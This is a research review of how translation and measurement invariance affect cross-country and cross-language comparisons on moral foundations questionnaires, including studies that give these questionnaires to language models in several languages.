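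Kusano and colleagues illustrate this with a scale of eight statements about whether a society is fair and works as it should, answered by people in 30 countries. Under the alignment method, 52% of the parameters differed between countries. The ordinary averages still correlated at .60 with World Bank indicators of good government, as one would expect if people notice when their country is badly run. Alignment reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened the correlation with good government. The researchers conclude that alignment removed real differences along with any bias.

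This is good evidence that the ordinary averages contain useful information. It is weaker evidence against alignment, because 52% is more than twice Muthén and Asparouhov's limit of 25%. The approach is also harder to apply to moral values. Good government has indicators that don't depend on the questionnaire, but it is less obvious what a country's average concern for loyalty or care should correlate with.

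Purity scores can plausibly be checked against religiosity, but a poor translation could distort that correlation. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on Kusano and colleagues' work, reports a simulation in which intercepts shift between countries. Random shifts weaken and destabilize correlations between national scores and outside indicators. Shifts in the same direction as the trait inflate these correlations, and shifts in the opposite direction suppress them.

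An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose countries' true purity averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate at .60 with national religiosity. Translation then shifts each country's average up or down, and these errors have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Pattern of translation errors | Correlation of purity scores with religiosity |
|---|---|
| No errors | .60 |
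| Unrelated to religiosity or true purity | .51 |
| Higher scores in more religious countries | .83 |
| Lower scores in more religious countries | .00 |

The last two rows assume that the errors follow religiosity perfectly. The third pattern could arise if translators in religious countries chose familiar devotional phrases that people there readily endorse. A researcher who judged the questionnaire by its correlation with religiosity would then prefer the distorted scores to the correct ones.

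Kusano and colleagues tried to rule out one source of bias by adjusting for each sample's average age and share of women. The commentary objects that adjusting the total score does not correct bias in individual items. It agrees with them, however, that a failed invariance test should not by itself rule out comparison, and it recommends treating the failure as information and explicitly modeling its causes. For a moral questionnaire, this would mean recording who translated each item, which alternatives the translator rejected and how religious the respondents are, then testing whether these factors predict the mismatches.

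A failed invariance test is less of a problem for comparing groups within a country than for comparing countries. Harper and Rhodes cite an analysis by Brandt, He and Bender (2020), which found that the MFQ-1's lack of invariance did not change conclusions about how liberals and conservatives differ. If liberals and conservatives in a country read the same text, an item that is easy for everyone to agree with raises both groups' scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The effect does not cancel out when a researcher compares the average Pole with the average American, because they read different texts.

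In a December 2025 paper, Bratt takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries' average scores. For moral questionnaires, this could mean asking how large a translation error would have to be to produce the observed gap. Wording alone could explain the purity gap of 1.68 points between Egypt and Ireland only if the six Arabic items were, on average, 1.68 points easier to agree with, on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. That is hard to believe, though a habit of giving high ratings could account for part of the gap. Russia and France differ by only 0.16 points, a gap that one Russian item could produce by being a single point too easy to agree with.

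## What happens when language models answer the translated questionnaires?

In surveys of people, language and country almost always change together. But a single language model can answer the same questionnaire in eight languages, and several research teams have looked for differences in the values a model expresses in each language. The models' scores do differ between languages, in one older model by as much as two points on a five-point scale. However, these differences often don't match those between human speakers of the languages, and none of the studies reports an invariance test of the models' answers.

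### Scores from models that could not answer

Early multilingual models did not chat, so researchers had to derive moral scores from them indirectly. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, used XLM-R, a model that covers many languages at once, and five models that each cover only Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English or German. These models convert a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings should get similar lists. The team turned embeddings into scores in three steps:

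1. They inserted 64 verbs with good or bad connotations into ten question templates, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averaged the embeddings of each verb's questions.
2. They looked for the direction in which these averages differed most. Only the verbs varied, so this direction should run from bad to good.
3. They scaled the direction so that the original verbs lay between -1 and 1. The position of any new sentence along it is that sentence's score.

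This score reflects how good or bad a sentence sounds, not how much someone agrees with it. "Someone suffered emotionally" sounds bad, but a person who cares about suffering rates it as highly relevant to right and wrong. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore turned the MFQ-1's relevance items into plain statements and reversed the sign of a score where necessary.

The researchers took the translated items from the theory's website, but the models had trouble with negation and with single words that carry strong connotations. So the researchers reworded eight statements in English and copied the changes by hand into each translation. The table shows three of the reworded statements.

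| Original item | Change in wording | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It can never be right to kill a human being. | "Never" removed | Reversed |
| One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal. | "Best" instead of "worst" | Reversed |
| I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural. | "Right" instead of "wrong," and "natural" instead of "unnatural" | Not reversed |

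Reversing the score undoes the first change but not the second, because only the first produces an exact opposite. Nearly everyone denies that hurting an animal is one of the best things a person could do, including people who wouldn't call it one of the worst. Someone who condemns unnatural acts may not approve of an act just because it is natural. Hämmerl and colleagues acknowledge that the rewording may have changed what the statements imply. The people they compared the models with had rated the original items, so even in English the models and the people were responding to different wording.

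None of the models' scores matched the average human pattern in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. The team had no human data for Arabic, and most of the other samples came from universities. Scores varied between languages, but not in ways that would follow from cultural differences. XLM-R's profiles in the five languages were somewhat more similar to each other than those of the five separate models, which is weak evidence that sharing a model makes the languages' profiles more alike.

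A single word could change a score considerably. The German version of the attention check about math describes someone who shows *gute Leistungen* ("good achievements"), and both models that process German gave it a moderately positive score. The English, Chinese and Czech versions scored close to zero, as a morally neutral statement should. In a separate test, XLM-R scored the German *Pures Gift* ("pure poison") at 0.65 and the English "Pure poison" at -0.69, while the German-only model scored the German phrase at -0.61. XLM-R's positive score is probably due to *Gift* looking like the English word for a present. In a multilingual model, a word can pick up connotations from another language.

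### Four chat models in eight languages

Chat models can choose an answer, so researchers no longer need to reword the items. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral NeMo. Each model answered the questionnaire 100 times in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Newer models have since replaced all four models. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and in a journal in September 2025.

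The items came from Atari and colleagues' official translations. Aksoy translated the instructions by machine and had native speakers check them. To prevent refusals, the instructions not only gave the answer scale but also banned words such as "cannot," "however" and "important," along with any negative sentences about the subject. But the lowest answer option, "Does not describe me at all," is a negative sentence. A model that strictly followed the ban on negative sentences would have avoided this option and scored higher on everything, and the strength of the effect could depend on how the ban was worded in each language.

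The table shows the languages in which the two OpenAI models scored lowest and highest on each foundation, on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5.

| Foundation | GPT-4o-mini, lowest | GPT-4o-mini, highest | GPT-3.5-Turbo, lowest | GPT-3.5-Turbo, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.92 (Arabic) | 4.95 (Japanese) | 3.60 (Arabic) | 4.99 (French, Russian) |
| Equality | 2.37 (Spanish) | 3.46 (Arabic) | 2.11 (Spanish) | 3.14 (Russian) |
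| Proportionality | 3.48 (Spanish) | 4.55 (Japanese) | 2.62 (Arabic) | 4.77 (Russian) |
| Loyalty | 3.21 (Chinese, Spanish) | 3.92 (English) | 2.46 (Spanish) | 4.40 (Russian) |
| Authority | 3.41 (French) | 4.04 (Japanese) | 2.43 (Spanish) | 4.49 (Russian) |
| Purity | 2.72 (Chinese) | 3.85 (Farsi) | 2.74 (Spanish) | 3.92 (Russian) |

Care was the highest foundation for both models in every language, and equality was the lowest for GPT-4o-mini in every language. The two models' profiles otherwise have little in common. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest in Russian on five of the six foundations and tied for highest on care. This looks more like a tendency to choose the upper answer options in Russian than a set of Russian values. GPT-4o-mini did not show this pattern with the same Russian text, so the translation alone cannot explain it.

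Aksoy concludes that multilingual models do not impose English moral norms on other languages, because scores differed by language and the size of the differences depended on the model. Both effects are highly statistically significant. But 100 runs of one model are not equivalent to 100 respondents, because the runs can produce nearly identical scores. In French, for example, Llama 3.1 had a care score of 5.00 with a standard deviation of zero. When scores vary this little between runs, almost any difference is statistically significant, even one caused by a single badly translated item.

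A model's answers in another language can also differ from its English answers without being any closer to those of the language's speakers. In Atari and colleagues' 19-nation test, Japan had the lowest average on every foundation except purity, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher on care, proportionality and authority in Japanese than in any of the other seven languages.

The averages for purity fit better. The next table sets the two models' scores beside the national averages from that test.

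| Language | National averages | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.74 to 4.19 | 3.75 | 2.83 |
| English | 2.51 to 3.80 | 3.35 | 3.18 |
| French | 2.95 to 3.09 | 3.44 | 3.64 |
| Japanese | 2.63 | 3.57 | 3.19 |
| Russian | 3.25 | 3.23 | 3.92 |
| Spanish | 2.54 to 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.74 |

GPT-4o-mini scores within the human range, or within a few hundredths of it, in four of the six languages. GPT-3.5-Turbo does so only in English and Spanish, and the English range is so wide that most scores would fit. The agreement also depends on purity, the foundation with the least trustworthy human averages. Aksoy says the MFQ-2 has demonstrated measurement invariance, but purity failed the published test.

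One of the purity results is probably a mistake. Aksoy reports that purity scores were consistently higher in the languages the study classes as WEIRD (English, French, Russian and Spanish) than in the other four. For GPT-4o-mini, the printed averages are 3.47 for the WEIRD languages and 3.21 for the rest. But averaging the scores for the individual languages gives 3.21 for the WEIRD languages and 3.47 for the rest, which matches the sign of the reported test statistic. The two printed averages seem to have been swapped. For this model, purity was higher in the non-WEIRD languages, mostly because of Farsi and Arabic.

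The human comparison also covers fewer languages than Aksoy lists. In the introduction, Aksoy describes the human data as covering the same languages, but the comparison leaves out Chinese and Farsi for lack of data. Atari and colleagues had used these two languages only in earlier rounds of development. The study therefore has no human scores for half of the non-WEIRD group.

For each of the other six languages, Aksoy drew 100 human responses, grouped by language rather than country. GPT-4o-mini's scores did not differ significantly from people's on loyalty or authority, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's did not differ significantly on loyalty or proportionality. These tests pool all six languages, so a score that is too high in Japanese can cancel out one that is too low in Arabic.

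### Chinese and American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested more models in fewer languages. They gave the MFQ-2 in English and Chinese to ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered 20 times under each of six conditions, which combined the two languages with three system prompts. One prompt told the model it was from China, another told it that it was from the United States, and the third did not mention nationality.

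The team compared the models with 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents from Atari and colleagues' research. They first standardized each set of 36 ratings by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes a general tendency toward high or low ratings, like the one GPT-3.5-Turbo seemed to have in Russian. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each person's ratings and each model's, which for standardized ratings equals the ordinary correlation.

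All 20 models resembled the Americans more than the Chinese, and whether a model came from China or the United States made no detectable difference on the MFQ-2. Averaged over all conditions, the similarity between a model and an individual person was .207. Using the language of that person's country raised it by only .017, and naming the country in the system prompt raised it by .014.

The models' answers may be closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's partly because of the human data. Even the Chinese respondents' average ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. This can happen if Chinese respondents differ more from one another or if their answers contain more error, because almost any set of ratings will then correlate less with theirs. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Haslett and colleagues found that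 the difference was substantially larger for all 20 models than for the Chinese average.

Standardizing also does not correct a fault in a single item. If the Chinese wording makes one loyalty item unusually easy to endorse, that item will still be relatively high in the Chinese respondents' profiles, and a model that answers in English will not match that high score. The respondents probably come from an earlier round of the MFQ-2's development, so the invariance test in 19 nations does not cover them.

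Haslett and colleagues note that Aksoy's finding of higher purity scores in Western languages conflicts with other research, which links a Western slant to low purity ratings. The misplaced averages for GPT-4o-mini may explain some of this conflict, although the other three models in Aksoy's study did score higher on purity in the WEIRD languages.

### A questionnaire used only as a diagnostic

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how models judge moral dilemmas and covers the Moral Foundations Questionnaire only in a short appendix. The researchers gave each model several versions of the prompt and averaged the answers for each of the five foundations. The original study tested seven models in Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. The 2026 revision replaced German and Urdu with Arabic and Russian and used 13 open-weight models, which anyone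 can download and run.

In both versions, care scores were high in most or all languages, and scores on the other foundations varied. According to the original, Spanish answers emphasized loyalty and Hindi answers emphasized authority and purity. According to the revision, purity again stood out in Hindi, Russian had a markedly low loyalty score, and Chinese had fairly high scores on all five foundations.

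These details of the revision are not yet reliable enough to use. According to a note under the new results, the figure and the description of individual languages still come from the previous set of languages, pending new results for Arabic and Russian. But the description discusses Arabic and Russian, which were not in the previous set. Either the note is out of date or the text does not match the data.

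Farid and colleagues treat these scores only as a diagnostic that complements their analysis of the models' decisions. They warn that direct answers to a questionnaire may depend on the prompt and need not reflect stable values. Their analysis of decisions relies partly on dilemmas that people wrote and judged in their own languages.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, a January 2026 study of moral dilemmas, uses the six foundations of the MFQ-2 only as labels for the considerations that appear in dilemmas and in models' explanations, and states that it does not measure human traits.

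### Do the models read the questions?

Human surveys exclude people who fail attention checks, but most studies of models skip this step. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) applied this step to six small open-weight models, including two that specialize in Norwegian. They used a Norwegian version of the MFQ-1 that Enstad and Finseraas validated in 2024, and compared the models with the 1,282 Norwegians in that study.

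Andersen and Dichas scored each item by taking the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each as its next word, instead of asking the model to write out an answer. To pass the attention check, a model had to rate the math item at 3 or lower and the statement that it is better to do good than bad at 4 or higher. The Norwegian respondents passed 92.2% of the time, and Andersen and Dichas required the same of the models.

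Three of the six models failed, including both that specialize in Norwegian. Their average scores still looked close to human ones, but a model can get such scores even if its answers don't depend on the questions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the six digits gets 3.5 on every item and a total of 21 on every foundation. Norwegian respondents' average totals were 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity, so such a model can appear to share the average Norwegian's values on three of the five foundations.

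A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed in 99% of cases when 1 stood for the lowest answer, but in only about 30% when the team reversed the numbering. It seems to have responded more to the position of the digit than to the meaning of its label.

Only Gemma 4 (in a version with 4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B passed with both numberings. To measure how far each was from the Norwegian average, Andersen and Dichas used the squared Mahalanobis distance:

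d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x contains the model's five scores, μ contains the Norwegian averages, and Σ describes how much Norwegians vary on each foundation and how their scores on different foundations correlate. A deviation counts for less if Norwegians often deviate in the same way. Among Norwegians, d² averages about 5, the number of foundations.

Reversing the numbering, which changed no moral words, cut Gemma 4's d² almost in half, from 5.42 to 2.80. Averaging its scores over the two numberings gave a d² of 3.65, which puts Gemma 4 closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is. It still differed consistently from people, with totals of about 33 for care and fairness, compared with 27 for the Norwegians. Qwen3-14B, with a d² of 6.26, also scored much higher than people on purity (26.7 against 20.0).

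When the team told the models to answer as a Norwegian adult taking a web survey, the distances fell to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and 2.37 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B now passed the attention check with the reversed numbering about 98% of the time. Andersen and Dichas call this persona neutral because it includes no data about Norwegian answers. But it also describes the respondent as having a moderate view of morality, which may have pulled extreme ratings toward the middle.

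### When "yes" means something else

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) includes the newest models in this research. The researchers gave 85 Moral Foundations Vignettes and 20 stories of their own to eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Qwen3.8-27B. They used up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese and 45 in French and Korean, and collected 1.1 million replies.

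The team varied the question as well as the language. They asked models whether an act was wrong, whether it was right, or whether it *wasn't* wrong. The models could answer in a free sentence, start with "yes" or "no," or choose a letter that stood for a complete statement. The team scored many replies twice, once by the first word and once by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge the whole sentence.

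The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. Languages differ in how they answer a question such as "Do you not agree?" In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") can confirm that the speaker does not agree, while German and French have words for contradicting a negative, *doch* and *si*. Even if the story is translated perfectly, a program that counts every "yes" as agreement will therefore record some judgments backwards, and more often in some languages than in others.

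In every language, the models also leaned toward answering "no" to ordinary questions. On average, the share of replies supporting the same judgment differed by 0.22 depending on whether the question called the act wrong or right. Huang and colleagues could cancel out this bias because they asked every question both ways.

With these habits averaged out, language made less difference than the choice of model. Huang and colleagues compared how strongly each model condemned each story. One model's results in two languages correlated at .88 on average, while two models' results in the same language correlated at .81. They then removed what all the models had in common in each language and looked for the closest match to each of the 48 combinations of model and language. In 39 cases, the closest match was the same model in another language, where about five would be expected by chance.

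When the models answered in free sentences, however, only 15 of the 48 closest matches came from the same model. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not establish, that the free sentences were too often completely one-sided to preserve small differences between models. The same model's advantage also disappeared on clear violations, which every model condemned.

### How the studies handled translation and invariance

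The table compares the sources of the wording and the human data. Neither Farid and colleagues nor Haslett and colleagues name the source of the translated items when describing their methods.

| Study | Questionnaire | Wording in the other languages | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hämmerl and colleagues | MFQ-1, partly reworded | Theory's website, then changes by hand | Four countries, original items |
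| Aksoy | MFQ-2 | Official items, machine-translated instructions | 100 people per language, in six of eight languages |
| Haslett and colleagues | MFQ-2 | Source not named | 517 Chinese and 515 Americans |
| Farid and colleagues | MFQ-1 | Source not named | None for the questionnaire |
| Andersen and Dichas | MFQ-1 | Validated Norwegian version | 1,282 Norwegians |
| Huang and colleagues | Vignettes | Evaluative terms chosen for each language | Published ratings in English |

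A validated or official translation is the better choice, but validation with people does not show that a questionnaire is valid for models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must test invariance between humans and models before they interpret a model's score as they would a person's. Multilingual studies also need invariance between the language versions when a model answers them. Atari and colleagues' results from 19 nations establish neither kind of invariance because they come from human respondents.

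The usual tests rely on how answers to different items vary together, so most of these studies could not have run them. Andersen and Dichas asked each item in a fresh conversation, so a model's answer about chastity had no connection to its answer about disgust. When they tried to simulate respondents by drawing answers from the stored probabilities, the relationships between items fell to almost zero. Repeating a questionnaire 100 times, as Aksoy did, does not help if each item is a separate prompt.

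Researchers can instead treat many models as respondents. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. In people, scores on normally worded and reversed items correlated negatively, as expected, at -.69 to -.82. In the models, the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81. Models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite, and response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in their answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people. The MFQ-2 has no reversed items, so a model that gives higher ratings in one language than in another, whatever the statement, will appear to hold all six moral concerns more strongly in that language.

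## How much of a model's difference between languages comes from the translation?

No published study appears to have measured how much of a model's difference between languages on a moral foundations questionnaire comes from the translation. Evidence from related tasks suggests that poor translation is not the main reason models perform worse in Arabic or Hindi than in English. But a model's questionnaire scores in two languages often differ by only a few tenths of a point, and a change in wording alone could produce a difference that small.

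### What changes along with the language

Switching a questionnaire from English to Arabic changes several things at once. The table lists them, with a way to check each one.

| What changes | How it can move the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the items | The word for "chastity" also covers modest behavior in general | Use several translations in the same language |
| Answer options | "Slightly relevant" becomes "rather unimportant" | Keep the items and replace the labels |
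| Instructions | A ban on negative sentences discourages the lowest answer | Keep the items and change only the language of the instructions |
| Command of the language | The model misses a negation or an idiom | Add attention checks and comprehension questions |
| Training text | The model has learned different associations from Arabic and English texts | Give the same translation to models with different training data |
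| Chance | The same prompt produces a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next | Repeat the questionnaire, or average over the model's answer probabilities |

People who say that a model has different values in Arabic usually attribute the difference to the training text. The causes in all the other rows of the table can produce the same numbers.

The language of the instructions can greatly affect a model's performance. In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2026) tested how well Llama 3.1 recognized moral foundations in the same Chinese news sentences when the instructions were in English or Chinese. They scored it with F1, which is 1 when the model's labels match the human labels perfectly. The version with 8 billion parameters scored .53 with English instructions and .42 with Chinese ones, while the version with 70 billion parameters scored .51 with English and .60 with Chinese. The sentences were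 identical, so their wording cannot explain either gap.

The amount of training text can also affect a model's scores when the questions stay the same. Hämmerl and colleagues gave the same machine-translated questions about right and wrong to XLM-R, which was trained on 4.4 gigabytes of Czech, and to a Czech-only model trained on 80. The multilingual model's scores correlated with human judgments at .74, and the Czech model's at .81. In Arabic the difference in training text was smaller (5.4 gigabytes against 24), and the two models matched human judgments about equally well. Using one model for several languages may also make the scores more similar across languages. XLM-R's German and English scores correlated at .95, while those of the separate German and English models correlated at .89.

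### Why invariance tests with people do not settle the question

A Norwegian translation that has passed an invariance test with human respondents may still work differently for a model, because the test depends on variation among people. In the Norwegian data that Andersen and Dichas used, people's care and fairness scores correlated at .61. Their loyalty, authority and purity scores correlated with one another at .64 to .67, but with care and fairness at only .08 to .37. These patterns exist because the 1,282 respondents differed in upbringing, religion and politics.

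If a researcher runs a single model 1,282 times, the answers differ only because the program draws each one at random from the model's answer probabilities. This is like one person taking the questionnaire 1,282 times and forgetting the earlier attempts each time. A run that happens to rate chastity at 5 instead of 4 is no more traditional than the others, so there is no reason to expect its rating of authority to be higher too. Putting all the items in one conversation can create correlations, because earlier answers influence later ones. But these correlations reflect the model's tendency to stay consistent with the text so far, and people's answers need not correlate in the same way.

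The intercepts and loadings from a human study describe how people's answers depend on their concerns, but a model's answers may depend on the wording differently. A small model may interpret a Norwegian idiom literally, even if the idiom means to Norwegians exactly what the English phrase means to Americans. Conversely, a model prompted in German may not reproduce Germans' hesitation about taking pride in their country's history.

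### Comparing a model with people who read the same text

Some researchers compare a model with people who answered the same translation, as Andersen and Dichas did in Norwegian, rather than comparing the model's answers across languages. If a word in the translation makes an item easier to agree with, it should raise the model's and the people's scores equally and leave the difference between them unchanged.

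This works only if the wording affects the model as it affects speakers of the language. Let P be the score people would have without the shift in wording, and M the score the model would have. The observed difference is then:

(M + shift for the model) − (P + shift for people) = (M − P) + (shift for the model − shift for people)

If a Norwegian word raises people's ratings by 0.5 points and the model's by only 0.1, the model's rating will appear 0.4 points lower relative to people's than it otherwise would. This error disappears only when the two shifts are equal.

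Cheng and Hale's results suggest that a model can interpret moral passages differently from native speakers even when nothing has been translated. They looked at a random sample of 100 passages that programs had labeled differently from native speakers. Some of these labels came from a version of Llama 3.1 that they had trained further on moral texts and that processed the Chinese directly. For passages about filial piety, native speakers tended to choose authority, whereas the model often chose only care. For passages about government, native speakers tended to choose loyalty, and the model authority or fairness. If a questionnaire item touches on duties to parents, the model and Chinese respondents may therefore be rating different concerns, even if both read the item in Chinese.

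The same model did recognize slang and idioms that machine translation had lost, so the two shifts may be closer for models that are proficient in the language. Researchers could test this item by item. If a model responds to wording as speakers do, it should give unusually high ratings in Arabic to the items that Egyptians find unusually easy to agree with. None of the questionnaire studies reports doing this.

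### Two translations in each language

Another approach is to give a model two independent translations of the questionnaire in each language. In an invented example, a model's purity scores are 3.2 and 3.8 with two Spanish translations, and 3.6 and 4.0 with two Arabic ones.

| | Translation A | Translation B | Average | Gap between translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
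| Arabic | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The gap between the languages is 0.3 points, smaller than the gap between translations within either language. A researcher with only one translation per language could have found Arabic higher by 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2 points, or Spanish higher by 0.2, depending on which translations they had.

Running the questionnaire more often doesn't help. If a researcher uses t translations and runs each one r times, then:

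variance of a language's average = (variance between translations) / t + (variance between runs) / (t × r)

In the example, the variance between translations is about 0.13. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging one hundred runs of one translation reduces the variance due to chance differences between runs to 0.0004, but the variance between translations is still 0.13. With two translations per language, the gap of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.36, so it could easily be due to how those particular translations were worded. With about 12 translations per language, the gap would be twice its standard error.

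Most studies of models use only one translation per language and run the model many times. Their significance tests can therefore show whether a difference in scores between two languages would recur with the same two texts, but not whether it would recur with two other, equally good texts.

The closest published study to this design, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gave models the 62 political statements of the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. It compared the official Spanish and French versions with new translations by DeepL, a machine translation service. The new texts differed substantially from the official ones, yet the answers to the two versions correlated at about .95 across all models, and the differences between languages were largely the same. However, some results for individual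 models depended on the version, including the gap between French and English scores on the economic scale for GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

This is the best evidence so far that differences between languages can remain when the translator changes, because the items are short statements like those in a moral questionnaire. A correlation of .95 leaves about 10% of the variance unshared, enough to matter for a six-item scale. The models also answered the two versions in separate sessions, and the paper says the comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of language and translation.

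A poor translator can widen the gaps considerably. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images, using three translation systems of decreasing quality. The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 68.8% with the best system to 64.4% and then 58.1%. For a much smaller model, the standard deviation between languages rose from about 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 1.6 to 13.2), although the model itself had not changed. The models' ranking stayed the same with all three systems, so comparing models is safer than comparing languages.

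Translations can agree with one another and still differ in meaning from the English. Almost all the bilingual students in Buchtel and colleagues' study chose *bu daode* for "immoral," although the term brings spitting to mind more readily than killing. If a dozen translators all chose it, their versions would show almost no variance but would share the same shift in meaning.

### Do models do better in English because of translation?

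Farid and colleagues argue that translation cannot explain the differences they found between languages in models' judgments of moral dilemmas. Part of their evidence comes from a set of dilemmas originally written in Chinese. If translation errors were the main problem, models should do best on the originals, but based on the scores in the paper's tables, the 13 models averaged an F1 of .46 on the Chinese originals, .52 on the English translation and .51 on the Russian one. This evidence is weak because each item was a choice between two answers, so random guessing would score about .5.

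Farid and colleagues also checked whether the translated dilemmas had kept their meaning. They converted the texts into embeddings and plotted a random sample of ten dilemmas from each of three groups. Translations of the same dilemma lay close together. This rules out gross errors in the sample, but the embeddings come from LaBSE, which was trained to place translations near one another. They would hardly change if a translation used an old-fashioned word for "decency". Farid and colleagues acknowledge that connotations may be lost even when the literal meaning survives.

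Farid and colleagues conclude that the advantage of English persists even without translation. Their main evidence is UniMoral, a collection of dilemmas with human judgments in six languages. They describe both the dilemmas and the judgments as native to each language. The models' average F1 against those judgments was .75 in English, .63 in Spanish, .62 in Chinese, .57 in Russian, .47 in Arabic and .32 in Hindi.

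But only the judgments are native. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, describe how they built the collection. A language model wrote some of the dilemmas in English and rephrased others from Reddit posts, and a translation program put them all into the other five languages. People then checked the translations by hand, and native speakers chose what they would do. (Kumar and Jurgens are also among the authors of the later paper that calls the dilemmas native.)

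Kumar and Jurgens print an example whose Chinese translation has several errors. A police officer named Kevin has to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. The Chinese text first calls the cousin *tangxiong*, a cousin on the father's side, but the option to arrest him uses *biaoxiongdi*, a word for other kinds of cousin. The other option in English is to hold off on the arrest and investigate further, at the risk that the real criminal will claim more victims. The Chinese version, as printed, mentions the risk but leaves out the action. It also translates "claim" with a verb that means "assert." Nobody can sensibly choose an option that contains no action, so F1 scores on items like this one partly measure the translation.

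The results for single models are more convincing than the averages. The table shows four rows from the UniMoral results.

| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | .77 | .90 | .79 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | .90 | .90 | .34 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | .67 | .13 | .13 |
| Average of 13 models | .75 | .47 | .32 |

All the models answered the same Arabic and Hindi texts. Llama 3.1 scored higher on them than on the English ones, so the translations can't be bad enough to explain Gemma's .13. Such low scores don't look like the result of different values either. A model that always picks the same option gets .33 if each option is correct half the time, and less if that option is correct less often. Replies that the scoring program cannot interpret could also lower the score. Eleven of the 13 models scored .35 or lower in Hindi, which suggests that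 most of them were not really comparing the two options.

Another way to exclude translation is to keep the text of the dilemma the same and change only the language in which the model reasons. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* varied the language of the dilemma and the language of reasoning separately. It puts the bias from translation at less than 0.025 standard deviations and the effects on the models' judgments at more than 1.6. It also reports that the effects were larger for the set of translations that were closer to the originals, as measured by embeddings. If poor translation caused the effects, they should have been smaller for that set.

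The paper also argues that a translation fault would affect all models alike, whereas the models reacted differently. Some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, remained balanced, but others did not. This argument is less persuasive because models can differ in how they interpret the same flawed sentence. Still, with a gap this large, it is hard to attribute most of the effect on dilemmas to translation.

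### Can moral content survive machine translation?

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) tested whether programs can still recognize moral concerns in translated texts. The language model Claude Sonnet translated 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. People had already labeled the English posts with the moral foundations they express. The embeddings of the English posts and their Polish translations had an average cosine similarity of .89, compared with about .30 for unrelated pairs. A second measure, which compares how the posts relate to one another in each language, gave .86.

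Skórski then trained one set of classifiers on the English posts and another on the Polish ones, and compared how well they recovered the labels using the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random post with a given label above a random post without it. The Polish classifiers' AUCs were usually only .01 to .02 lower. Authority had the largest gap on both platforms, .016 on Reddit and .019 on Twitter, and reached .047 for tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter." The gap for purity on Reddit was .001.

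The gap for authority may arise because Polish divides the English word between *władza* (power) and *autorytet* (an admired person), which also troubled the translators of the questionnaire. Skórski instead attributes the gap to cultural differences in how Poles express authority. That is less likely, because no Poles wrote or labeled these posts, so the Polish text differs from the English only through the translation.

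*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) found similar results for Schwartz's basic values, a different list of human values. It compared sentences originally in English with sentences machine-translated into English. Values appeared in 54.4% of the translated sentences and 28.3% of the original English ones. After the researchers corrected for this imbalance, a program detected values almost equally well in both, with F1 lower by .001 to .032 for the translated sentences. The news outlets and topics also differed between languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

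Cheng and Hale got much worse results in the other direction, from Chinese to English. They ran Chinese news sentences through Google Translate and then applied Mformer, a classifier for English moral language. Its F1 was .72 for care but only .21 for loyalty, slightly below the .23 expected from random guessing. Some of the errors clearly came from the translation. Google Translate gave a literal translation of an idiom for faking an accident to get compensation, and it turned a phrase that implied favoring someone into "look towards."

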